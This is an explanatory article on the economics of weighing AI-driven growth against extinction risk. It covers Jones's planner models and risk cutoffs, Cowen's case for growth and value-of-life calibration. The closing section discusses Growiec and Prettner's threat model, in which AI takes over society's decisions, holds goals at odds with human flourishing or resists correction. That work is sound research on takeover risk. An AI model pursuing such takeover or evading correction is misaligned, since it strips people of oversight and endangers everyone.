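# Whether future well-being should count apart from economic output when AI growth is weighed against risk

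## What output, consumption and well-being mean in this dispute

Advanced artificial intelligence could make the world far richer, but it could also kill everyone. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much of that risk to accept for the added wealth. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as a benefit: the goods an economy produces, the lives people lead with those goods, or the lives of people who do not exist yet.

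AI might make people much richer by automating research. American living standards have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the supply of human researchers has helped keep growth near that rate. If machines could come up with new ideas themselves, that limit would disappear, and growth might reach 10% a year or more. But an AI capable enough to do the world's research is also the kind that people have most reason to fear because of existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

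In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reduces the problem to a planner's decision about whether to switch on an AI that speeds up growth. If the planner switches it on, there is a probability δ (delta) that all humans die at once. If they survive, they all grow rich much faster than before. Jones asks how high δ can go before the planner should leave the AI off.

The planner is an imagined decision-maker who acts for all of humanity. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, pointed out that Jones's later work on paying to reduce the danger does not specify what body would pay. Imagining a planner is still useful because it separates the question of what to value from that of who decides.

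### Where the three come apart

Output is the goods and services an economy produces, which statisticians usually measure as gross domestic product (GDP). Consumption is the part of output that people use. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and economists call its yearly amount "utility" in their models. All three tend to rise together, which makes them easy to confuse.

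Output can fall without a matching fall in well-being when unpaid care replaces paid care. If a family pays a nurse to look after a grandfather and his son then takes over for nothing, the nurse's wages drop out of GDP, though the grandfather gets the same care. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, a study of living standards across countries, deal with this by grouping work done at home with leisure, as a use of time that people value directly. Consumption can also fall while GDP stays the same, as when a country puts more of this year's output into factories.

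Jones and Klenow's example of France shows how much living standards can differ from GDP. In 2005 French GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60%. But the French worked 535 hours a year per head of population, compared with 877 in the United States, lived about three years longer, and shared their consumption more equally. Taking all of this into account, Jones and Klenow put French living standards at 92% of American ones. The exact figure depends on the utility function they chose, as any such estimate does.

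A longer life at the same income is the case that matters most for AI. If people earn the same amount each year but live ten years longer, GDP per person does not change. Leaving out longevity can change conclusions about inequality. In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005) found that inequality between countries had not fallen up to the 1990s when measured by income alone, but had fallen when they included gains in longevity.

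AI could also produce output that no human ever consumes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers an economy in which AI agents use up resources for their own ends. Society has to choose a weight, λ, for how much this consumption counts as welfare. The consumption is pure waste if λ is zero, but if λ is one, the agents count as humanity's successors, and even a collapse of human consumption is acceptable if the agents' utility is high enough. Most of the literature on growth and risk counts only human welfare.

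### Four claims that share a slogan

Someone who wants well-being valued apart from output may be making any of four claims.

Being alive has a value that consumption does not measure. If consumption were all that a person lost by dying, a year of life would be worth one year's consumption. Americans seem to value it much more highly. In Jones's calibration, the value of a year of life, v(c), is about six times a year's consumption.

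Another claim is that extra output adds less and less well-being. Robert Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), ask whether a third car, yet another television or an extra year of life is worth more as people get richer. The car and the television have diminishing returns in a way that the extra year does not. This claim is separate from how much being alive is worth, since one could hold that life is precious and also that the millionth dollar does as much good as the first.

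A separate question, debated in population ethics, is whose well-being counts. Extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent later generations from being born. On the impersonal view, good lives add value even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed, so the loss includes the lives those generations would have had. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway, so those unlived lives do not count as a loss.

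A thousand dollars in fifty years will probably go to somebody richer than people are today, so it should do less good than a thousand dollars now. That is one reason to apply a consumption discount rate, the yearly rate at which future consumption loses weight. It is not a reason to think that a year of pain or happiness matters less if it is fifty years away. Giving well-being less weight simply because it comes later is called pure time preference. The Ramsey rule connects the consumption discount rate to the rate of pure time preference, but a person can discount future consumption steeply without discounting future well-being at all.

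A person can accept some of these claims without accepting them all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, places a high value on being alive but, in his baseline case, gives no weight to future generations. Someone who holds the impersonal view might care a great deal about people not yet born but doubt that extra wealth ever stops helping. The claims also don't all favour caution. If AI would greatly lengthen lives, placing a higher value on being alive strengthens the case for developing it quickly.

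In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that building advanced AI inside a growth-oriented economic system is likely to raise existential risk. If they are right, δ is larger than it would be in a differently organised economy. This argument resembles one of the four but is separate from them, because it concerns the size of δ and leaves open how large a δ is worth accepting.

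### Putting utility into symbols

A utility function turns a person's yearly consumption into a yearly amount of well-being. The standard one in this debate has a fixed part and a part that grows with consumption, by smaller and smaller steps:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person, in units where today's American average equals 1. The curvature, γ (gamma), is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The fixed part, ū, called the life constant, sets how good being alive is compared with being dead.

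When γ is above 1, the part of the formula that depends on consumption is negative and approaches zero as consumption rises, so ū is a ceiling on utility. Jones uses γ = 2 together with ū = 7, which gives an average American today a utility of 6. Doubling her consumption raises her utility to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no increase brings it to 7. With γ = 1 and ū = 6, she also starts at 6, but a tenfold increase raises her utility to 8.3, and there is no ceiling.

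### Why death needs a number

Most of economics can ignore the constant ū. When someone chooses between two cars, or between spending and saving, adding the same constant to both options doesn't affect the choice. Hall and Jones explain that the constant matters in questions of life and death, because these compare being alive with being dead, and it appears on only one side.

A planner who wants to weigh extinction has to assign a utility to being dead. Without that number, the planner can't calculate the average utility of the gamble on AI. The convention is zero. Jones rightly calls this a free normalisation, since any other number would work if the utility of the living shifted by the same amount. But the difference between the utility of being alive and that of being dead is not arbitrary. Without ū, the formula with γ = 2 gives an average American today a utility of −1, so every year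 she lives lowers the total and human extinction counts as an improvement.

To set the distance, economists look at what people pay for safety. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. It is what people would pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death. It doesn't measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person in danger. US policy uses about $10 million, though the Department of Transportation now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

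Jones gets from there to the utility function in two steps. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. With consumption of about $40,000 per person, a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. This ratio is v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c), where dividing by u′(c), the extra utility from a little more consumption, converts utility into goods. He then picks the ū that makes v(c) equal 6 at today's consumption. The 6 is rounded and fairly uncertain. His 2025 paper puts consumption at $56,000, which with the same $10 million would give 4.5. Replacing the $10 million with the Transportation Department's figure brings the ratio back up to 6.3.

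The formula also gives implausible results at low incomes. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figure. With γ = 3, it falls to zero at about $11,000. Taken literally, this means that anyone living on less would be better off dead, which a great many of those people evidently don't believe. Jones and Klenow had a milder version of this problem. They estimated such low utility for the poorest countries that dying at 50 instead of 80 barely lowered their measure of welfare, a result they thought extreme. The problem matters less when estimating how much better off Americans would be with ten times as much consumption, but it matters a good deal for a planner who is supposed to act for the whole world.

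Even where the arithmetic works, u(c) also leaves out much of what matters in a life. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that an objective made only of consumption, total utility or survival doesn't specify most of what would make life good after artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). Friendship, freedom and having something worthwhile to do could all change while c stayed the same.

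### From one life to a risk cutoff

The planner still has to get from one person's year to the whole future. A social welfare function does this by adding up utility over everyone alive in each year, and then over all the years:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N_t · u(c_t) dt

N_t is the number of people alive in year t, and ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference. Each of the four claims corresponds to a different symbol in this formula. ū represents the worth of being alive, and γ represents the diminishing value of output. Whether to count people not yet born affects N_t, and whether to give later well-being less weight affects ρ.

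The future counts differently for society as a whole than for any one person. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) works this out for a world with a constant yearly chance of extinction. An individual discounts future years for that chance and for the chance of her own death. For society, births offset deaths, and if the two balance, only the chance of extinction remains in the long run.

Adding up people's well-being also makes a certainty that 10% of people die as bad as a 10% chance that everybody dies. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that a planner who shared this feeling might tolerate less risk.

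Now the choice has an answer. Write U₀ for the welfare of a future without the AI and U_AI for the welfare of one in which it works. Because the dead count as zero, switching it on is worth (1 − δ) · U_AI, and the planner should do it whenever that is more than U₀. The break-even point is the risk cutoff, the highest one-time chance of extinction at which a given view still favours deploying AI:

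δ* = 1 − U₀ / U_AI

This treats the danger as a transition risk, which people face once, when a new technology arrives, rather than a state risk, which builds up with every year spent at a given level of technology.

A made-up case shows how much turns on the utility function. Suppose the AI raises everyone's consumption at a stroke and for ever, that consumption would otherwise never grow, and that population and lifespans stay as they are. The cutoffs are then:

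| What the planner values | Consumption doubles | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption itself, u(c) = c | 50% | 90% | any risk short of certainty |
| Utility with γ = 1 | 10% | 28% | any risk short of certainty |
| Utility with γ = 2 | 7.7% | 13% | 14% |
| Utility with γ = 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

A planner who values consumption itself would accept a 50% risk of human extinction in return for a doubling of income. An otherwise identical planner with γ = 3 would refuse an 8% risk even for limitless wealth. In Jones's fuller model, the economy grows even without AI, which further lowers the highest risk that a planner with γ above 1 would accept for limitless wealth.

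Beliefs about the actual risk do not settle the matter on their own. Jones cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. A planner with γ = 2, deciding on an AI that doubles consumption, would switch it on at a 5% risk and leave it off at 10%.

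## The case for letting output stand for future well-being

A planner who relies on a utility function has to choose values for γ and ū, and nobody can check afterwards whether they were right. Nor can anyone ask the people of 2100 how their lives are going. Output is easier to measure. Statisticians publish GDP every quarter, economists have long runs of figures to forecast from, and a government that has stifled growth finds out within a few years. If output and well-being usually rise together, it may be wiser to aim for output, because people can measure it.

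Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for putting growth first in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way of weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Cowen (2019), summarising the book, argues that this problem hardly matters when differences in wealth are very large. Almost anybody would live better in the United States than in Albania, or in the Denmark of today than in the Denmark of 1930. If a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, there is good reason to choose policies that lead to one.

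Small differences in growth become differences of that size because growth compounds. In the early 1960s South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa. If the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Cowen writes, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico. Two extra points a year treble a country's income in 55.5 years. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in 2018, Cowen said growth compounds because people seldom lose a good idea once they have it, so each generation can build on what the last one knew.

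Growth has also come with longer lives and less poverty. Cowen told Wiblin that if growth had been a percentage point slower over the past thousand years, people today would be extremely poor and might live to about 40. He added that whatever surveys show about income and happiness, they leave out everyone who died because nobody had yet invented the right medicine.

A planner who aims at output can also let people decide for themselves what a good life is. A believer, a painter and a pleasure-seeker can all do more of what they care about if they are richer. When Wiblin suggested that harmless drugs might one day make life ten times more enjoyable, Cowen answered that such a life might be no better, because it would have more pleasure and less of everything else. A planner with a utility function would have to take a side in that argument. Cowen concedes that someone who cares only about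 happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. He thinks the case is much stronger for those who also value beauty, discovery and justice.

### The conditions Cowen attaches

Cowen's target is "Wealth Plus", which is GDP adjusted for leisure, unpaid work at home and environmental sustainability. The French, for example, would get credit for their shorter hours. But each addition makes the target harder to measure, and ease of measurement was much of the appeal of using output. A review in Comment objected that the concept kept changing as Cowen added to it. Another review, the Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, questioned whether people could ever agree on what it means. Cowen points out that GDP already reflects many of the missing goods indirectly, since healthier people, for example, produce more. But taking more leisure usually lowers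 GDP. Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete*, concluded that economists need both GDP to measure the size of an economy and measures of well-being to show the true extent of its progress.

He also gives future well-being almost the same weight as present well-being, though he accepts that businesses should discount money. If he discounted future well-being heavily, compounding growth would count for little, because most of its benefits arrive late. But this weighting also makes extinction a greater loss, because extinction would destroy the distant future in which those benefits arrive.

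Rights limit what a government may do for growth. Cowen's examples of what they forbid are extreme, such as torturing and killing babies, and he describes his treatment of rights as a placeholder. He doesn't say whether exposing eight billion people to a chance of death without their consent would violate their rights. If it would, rights alone might forbid the gamble on AI, however much it might raise output. But a rule that strict would be hard to follow, since cars and power stations also impose small risks of death on people who never agreed to them.

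The most important condition here is that growth must be sustainable. Wiblin asked why Cowen wanted to speed up growth rather than make sure it never fell to zero. Cowen replied that his rule already covers this: "If it's going to go to zero, you're knocked out of the box." Earlier drafts of the book said much more about existential risk, but he cut those passages because other authors had taken up the subject, not because he had changed his mind. He put the chance of a collapse into violence and poverty within a thousand years at 10% or more. He also accepted that maximising growth is the wrong guide if civilisation may well end soon.

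### What Cowen says about AI

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) declines to estimate the chance that AI will soon end civilisation. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for doom because it is easier to describe how a world could be destroyed than how a changed one might hold together.

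He also argues that people cannot choose to stay where they are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He expects upheaval either way, and sees the choice as whether to have the benefits of AI along with it. He writes that "we should take the plunge," though he supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) and has funded some of it.

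None of this means that more output is worth a given risk of extinction. Cowen doubts that anyone can know δ or keep the AI switched off, so he doesn't compare δ with a cutoff. But being unable to estimate a risk is no reason to treat it as small. Even if each way of losing control of AI is unlikely, there could be so many that the chance of at least one happening is high.

In 2018 Cowen was more cautious about another uncertain technology, genetic engineering. He told Wiblin that most people should be "deeply agnostic" about it, and probably more worried than enthusiastic, because it might matter more than nuclear weapons and civilisation was doing acceptably without it. His case for plunging ahead with AI therefore depends heavily on the claim that there is no safe status quo to preserve. Someone who valued well-being apart from output could accept that claim and also favour plunging ahead.

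His later statements mostly concern the drawbacks of slowing down. In a podcast described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who fear AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (December 2025), he recommended a paper on how technological development can itself reduce risk. He opposed government brakes on AI in a March 2026 article in The Free Press, arguing that America's enemies wouldn't use them.

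By September he was challenging the worriers to make predictions that an investor could use, according to Yglesias (2026) in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. Yglesias replied that the advice he had received from them was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. Markets are in any case a poor guide to the chance of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet.

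### What an output-maximiser would risk

Without Cowen's conditions, the rule is simply to choose whatever gives the highest expected output. With output in place of welfare, and extinction reducing output to zero, the risk cutoff for an AI that multiplies output by k is

δ* = 1 − 1/k.

If AI would raise output tenfold, expected output increases as long as the risk of extinction is below 90%. At a risk of 89%, expected output still goes up by a tenth, while the expected number of deaths is 7.1 billion. For a hundredfold gain, the cutoff is 99%.

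Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the optimistic prediction that American growth will rise from 2% a year to between 10% and 15%. At 10%, the economy would after about 30 years be ten times as large as it would have been at 2%. The Korea Times column *From AI boom to economic bust* reports his prediction but calls such hopes an illusion. It argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by only 20%. Even for that gain, an output-maximiser would accept a risk of almost 17%, the same as the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

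The danger might instead return every year that the AI runs. If output grows at a rate g and the yearly risk is δ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), and output for those who survive is e^(gT) times its starting level. Multiplying the two gives expected output of e^((g−δ)T). With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, this gives:

| Years | Chance that humanity survives | Output if it does (today = 1) | Expected output |
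|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 61% | 148 | 90 |
| 100 | 37% | 22,000 | 8,100 |
| 200 | 14% | 485 million | 66 million |

After 69 years, extinction is more likely than not, yet expected output is about 500 times its starting level. Expected output keeps rising because output in the futures where people survive grows faster than the probability of survival falls.

If g and δ are constant, a planner who maximises output and runs the AI in the first year will run it for ever, because the decision doesn't depend on how rich people already are. If the economy would grow safely at 2% without AI, this planner prefers the AI whenever the yearly risk is below 8%. At a yearly risk of 7%, humanity has about one chance in 1,100 of lasting a century.

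In a 2022 interview, Cowen put a similar gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes the question, which offers a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, with the option to keep playing, double or nothing. Tsipursky (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round increases the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.2, but the chance that any Earth is left is about one in 840. A second Earth would add people as well as goods, so a planner who added up well-being could make the same mistake, which comes from giving every doubling its full value, however much there already is.

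Cowen departs from the output rule when he considers how long civilisation might last. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that his argument depends on a time horizon that is neither too long nor too short. If civilisation could last a very long time, "you just become completely risk-averse" and care only about safety. He recalled once guessing, half seriously, that humanity had another 700 or 800 years.

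An output-maximiser would accept a higher risk of extinction over a longer horizon. In a May 2026 talk described by New Savanna (2026), Cowen expected AI to raise growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%. After 30 years, that would make the economy 16% larger than it would be without the extra growth, enough for an output-maximiser to accept a 14% risk of extinction. After 700 years, the economy would be about 30 times larger, and the acceptable risk would be 97%.

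Cowen's remark makes more sense if well-being has a limit and output doesn't. He told Wiblin that technology might make human life "twice as good and quite a bit longer", but doubted it could make life a hundred times better. Suppose, ignoring the extra length, that life becomes twice as good immediately with AI and a century from now without it. If civilisation lasts 700 years, AI adds 100 years' worth of today's well-being to the 1,300 that people would have had anyway, which justifies a risk of 7%. If civilisation lasts 7,000 years, the same gain justifies only 0.7%.

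### Why the proxy breaks when everyone may die

Cowen's examples show that much richer societies are better than poorer ones, but not how much better. For most policies, this ranking is enough. A government choosing between two tax reforms with fairly predictable effects can pick the one that leads to more wealth. But a planner choosing between gambles also needs to know how much good a gain would do compared with the harm from a loss. Maximising expected output assumes that doubling the economy would do as much good as losing all of it would do harm, and comparing Denmark with Burkina Faso can't establish that.

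Past growth can't establish it either. Cowen complained that surveys leave out the dead, and records of growth have a similar problem because they all come from a world that survived. Wiblin gave the example of the Soviet Union, whose rapid growth under Stalin helped make it a nuclear power. Cowen called that growth a huge plus on balance, since the Soviets stopped the Nazis. Wiblin agreed that it looked good in hindsight, but said that in 1948 or 1949 nobody could have known whether a nuclear standoff would be stable.

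Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argues in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that most economic mistakes can be put right, but extinction can't. A government can repeal a bad policy, and a country can rebuild after a war. Leigh adds a survival term to the welfare formula. It equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 permanently after extinction. A recession lowers consumption for a time but leaves the survival term at 1.

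If AI agents kept producing after everyone died, output might not fall to zero, and someone who cared only about maximising output would have no reason to object to the deaths. The formula above assumes that output ends with humanity, so it already reflects some concern for people.

### Limiting the risk, or pricing it

One reply is to maximise output subject to a limit on the risk of ruin, which is roughly what Cowen means by "sustainable". No policy could meet a limit of zero, because every future carries some risk of catastrophe, with or without AI. Setting a higher limit requires a judgement about how bad extinction would be, which can't be derived from output.

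The limit has to cover total risk over the whole period, not each year's risk, because a 1% risk every year leaves humanity with only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Even a total limit doesn't change how the planner weighs risks below it. If the limit were 1%, an output-maximiser would accept a 0.9% chance of extinction, or 72 million expected deaths, for a 1% rise in output. Under this reply, output remains the standard for choosing among options that are already safe enough, but not for deciding how much risk to take, which is the main question about AI.

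The other reply is to replace raw GDP with what people would pay. Economists already do this for road safety and pollution, using the value of a statistical life. In Jones's calibration, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so an American should want about 6% more consumption for the rest of her life in return for accepting a one-off 1% risk of death. Under the raw output rule, she should want only about 1% more.

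Leigh reports that the baseline case of Jones's later model justifies spending more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. In some other versions of the model, the figure is 1%. For comparison, Jones estimates that limiting deaths from COVID cost about 4% of GDP.

But a price that works for small risks can mislead when the stakes are large. Suppose the planner keeps the price of a year of life fixed at six years' consumption while AI makes everyone ten times richer. For each year of life, survivors gain nine years' worth of today's consumption and those who die lose six. The planner would accept up to a 60% risk of extinction. That is less than 90%, but the acceptable risk still approaches 100% as the promised wealth increases.

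To avoid this, the planner has to ask what people would pay for safety at every level of income, since a person with ten cars may give up a great deal of consumption to stay alive. Doing so amounts to working out the whole utility function. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) weighs AI in terms of utility, and in some versions of its model people would prefer never to develop AI that can do all human work. A planner who uses willingness to pay is no longer judging by output, even though the results are in dollars, because those dollars measure how much people value their lives.

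Poor people can pay less for safety than rich people, so a measure based on willingness to pay counts their lives for less unless the planner corrects for income. People who have not been born can't pay anything, and as Leigh points out, their interests affect policy only through the values of people alive today.

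## The case for valuing life apart from what people consume

Someone who becomes ten times richer gains less from another rise in income and has more to lose by dying. A planner has to account for both changes. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, first released as a 2023 working paper) offers two models for doing so. One addresses how long to run a dangerous AI, and the other whether to deploy it at all.

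### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, running the AI brings growth at a rate g and a yearly risk δ, as it did for the output-maximiser. Jones simplifies the problem by having all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner chooses T, humanity faces the whole risk immediately, and the survivors keep the higher consumption for ever. For a population of N with consumption of c₀ per person today, expected welfare is

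EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The planner should add years until one more would do as much harm as good. At that point δ · u(c) = g · u′(c) · c. Dividing both sides by δ · u′(c) · c gives the stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life at the income where the planner stops, and the right side is the points of growth the AI adds per point of risk. Population and time preference cancel out because growth and extinction affect the same people over the same period.

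Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year. Running it for one more year makes every later year 10% richer but adds a 1% chance of losing all those years. For an average American, that risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner runs the AI. But as people get richer, they care less about each extra dollar, and a year of life becomes worth a larger multiple of their annual consumption. Once that multiple reaches ten, the 1% risk cancels out the 10% gain, and the planner switches the AI off.

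If people valued only consumption, v would stay at 1 and the planner, like the output-maximiser, would never stop. With γ = 1, v equals 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today. Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk are:

| Curvature γ | Years the AI runs | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
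|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A 55-fold increase is enormous compared with the roughly 18-fold rise in American GDP per person since 1870. Even so, a one-in-three chance of killing everybody is a startling risk to accept for a planner who considers both the value of life and the diminishing value of money.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on, because it delivers only five points of growth per point of risk and a year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption. This holds for every γ in the table, because Jones sets ū so that v equals 6 today in each case. The highest yearly risk at which the planner would start is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%, whereas an output-maximiser would start at any risk below 10%. The decision to start therefore depends on how much people value being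 alive, and curvature affects only when to stop.

Jones calls his two yearly risks "completely made up", and 10% growth is a generous assumption. He also assumes that the economy does not grow while the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, let the economy grow by 2% a year during that time and spread the danger over the years in which the AI runs. The best running time fell from 37 years to 15 in the most affected case, and in another the planner no longer switched the AI on. The other cases changed less.

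### What unlimited wealth is worth

Jones's deployment model is the one-time choice from which the risk cutoff comes, with consumption growing at 2% a year if the planner leaves the AI off. The case of γ = 2 is simple enough to work out by hand. The utility function is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

In a world that would otherwise never grow, the planner risks a utility of 6 to gain 1 from infinite consumption, which gives the earlier cutoff of 1/7, or 14%.

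The life constant, ū, is set at 7. It has to be positive because without it, even infinite consumption would only raise an average American's utility from −1 to zero, the same as being dead. Any value above 1 would make her life worth living today, and 7 matches what Americans pay for safety.

Ordinary growth lowers the cutoff, because people would get much of the benefit of greater wealth without AI, though later. Jones discounts future utility at 2% a year, with 1% for ordinary deaths and 1% for time preference after allowing for births. At this rate, a permanent utility of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, utility is 1 short of 7 today, and the shortfall shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer. The discounted shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, so the future without AI is worth 325. Infinite consumption would remove the shortfall, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

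With 10% growth instead, the shortfall shrinks faster and adds up to 8.3. The future with AI is then worth 341.7, and the cutoff is 4.9%. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify only about two percentage points more risk than one that brought 10% growth.

Jones's general formula for infinite consumption with no change in death rates is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/(ρ−b+m))

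Here g₀ is growth without AI, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. With γ = 2, the first fraction is the 1/7 from the world without growth, and the second is the 1/2 that allows for ordinary growth. A higher value of life or faster growth without AI lowers the cutoff.

Jones gives these cutoffs, including some for an AI that also halves the death rate:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
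|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Jones's later slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), give a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, which fits the earlier figure of 1.9% for γ = 3 but not the 4.9% for γ = 2. The difference may arise because a later draft of the model, which Houlden summarises, separates the planner's discount rate from the rate that individuals apply to their own lives.

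### When AI also lengthens lives

An AI that could speed up research in general would probably speed up medical research too. In the Jones model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year whatever their age, so cutting it from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, this change raises the risk cutoff from 4.9% to 29%.

Halving the ordinary death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of a permanent utility of 7 from 350 to 467. Subtracting a shortfall of about 9 leaves 458, compared with 325 without AI. Very little of this gain comes from extra wealth. If the AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be 26%.

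Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction, and notes on a 2023 lecture Jones gave at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, describe the choice as "lives vs lives". Each increase in wealth adds less utility than the last, but a second century of life adds as many years as the first, each with its full utility, and extinction takes away the same kind of years. A person who faces a 0.5% yearly risk of death from disease and a 0.5% yearly risk from AI is as likely to survive as one who faces a 1% risk from disease alone.

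A planner who values life apart from consumption sees little benefit in a 55-fold rise in income but would take a substantial risk of extinction to cure cancer. If the planner discounts the future less, longer lives can justify even larger risks.

The size of the effect depends on generous assumptions, though. Real death rates rise steeply with age, roughly doubling every eight years of adult life, so halving them at every age would add about eight years to a life, not a hundred. Someone with 40 years left would then have 48, and for those extra years alone she should accept a risk of at most one in six, before any discounting. Jones also assumes that the death rate stays at 1% for ever if the planner refuses the AI, although medicine has long been improving without it. In a fair comparison, the AI would get credit only for cures that people would otherwise get too late or not at all.

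To justify the risk, the benefit also has to depend on the dangerous system. If a narrower AI could find most of the same cures without putting everyone at risk, those cures would be a reason to build the narrower AI instead. The planner in Jones's model can't choose that option.

### Who would want to take the gamble

Poorer people have reason to accept larger gambles than richer people. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones explained that an extra thousand dollars is worth much more to a poor person. If AI greatly raised living standards in poor countries, people there might tolerate more of its danger than Americans would.

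The stopping rule gives a rough idea of how the acceptable risk varies with consumption. With γ = 2, an American who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times what she consumes, so she would want to start an AI that brings 10% growth at any yearly risk below 4%. An American who consumes twice the average would want it only below about 0.8%. But the formula becomes unreliable at low consumption. Below about $11,400 a year, which is more than most of the world's people live on, it values a year of life at less than the goods consumed in it. The results are more believable with γ = 1. Someone who consumes a tenth of the American average would start the AI at a yearly risk below 2.7%, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

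Poor people would gain from the gamble only if the growth reached them. Jones's models give everyone the same increase in consumption, but extinction would kill everyone, including those who had not shared in the gains. A farmer in Malawi who expected most of the new wealth to go to shareholders in California would have less reason to accept the risk than those shareholders, despite being much poorer.

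The people who decide may be unusually willing to take risks. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may have more appetite for risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner worry similarly about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who may also feel that rivals leave them no choice. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, but he wrote *The A.I. Dilemma* before the move.

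### When the danger comes later

Jones's deployment model has only one kind of disaster, which happens immediately or never. In the version of *The Economics of p(doom)* that they revised in April 2026, Growiec and Prettner divide the danger into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that people cannot correct the goals when something later goes wrong. The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of human control, is

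p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50% probability, the total probability is 19%. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner should accept, and they don't claim to know the actual probabilities.

In their account, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because requiring people to approve every important decision would slow everything down. They expect growth of 20% to 30% a year with a takeover, in line with the historical growth of computing power, and assume 1.75% without one. The 1.75% is probably too low, since they also expect powerful AI under human control to raise growth somewhat. A higher figure would make the takeover less attractive.

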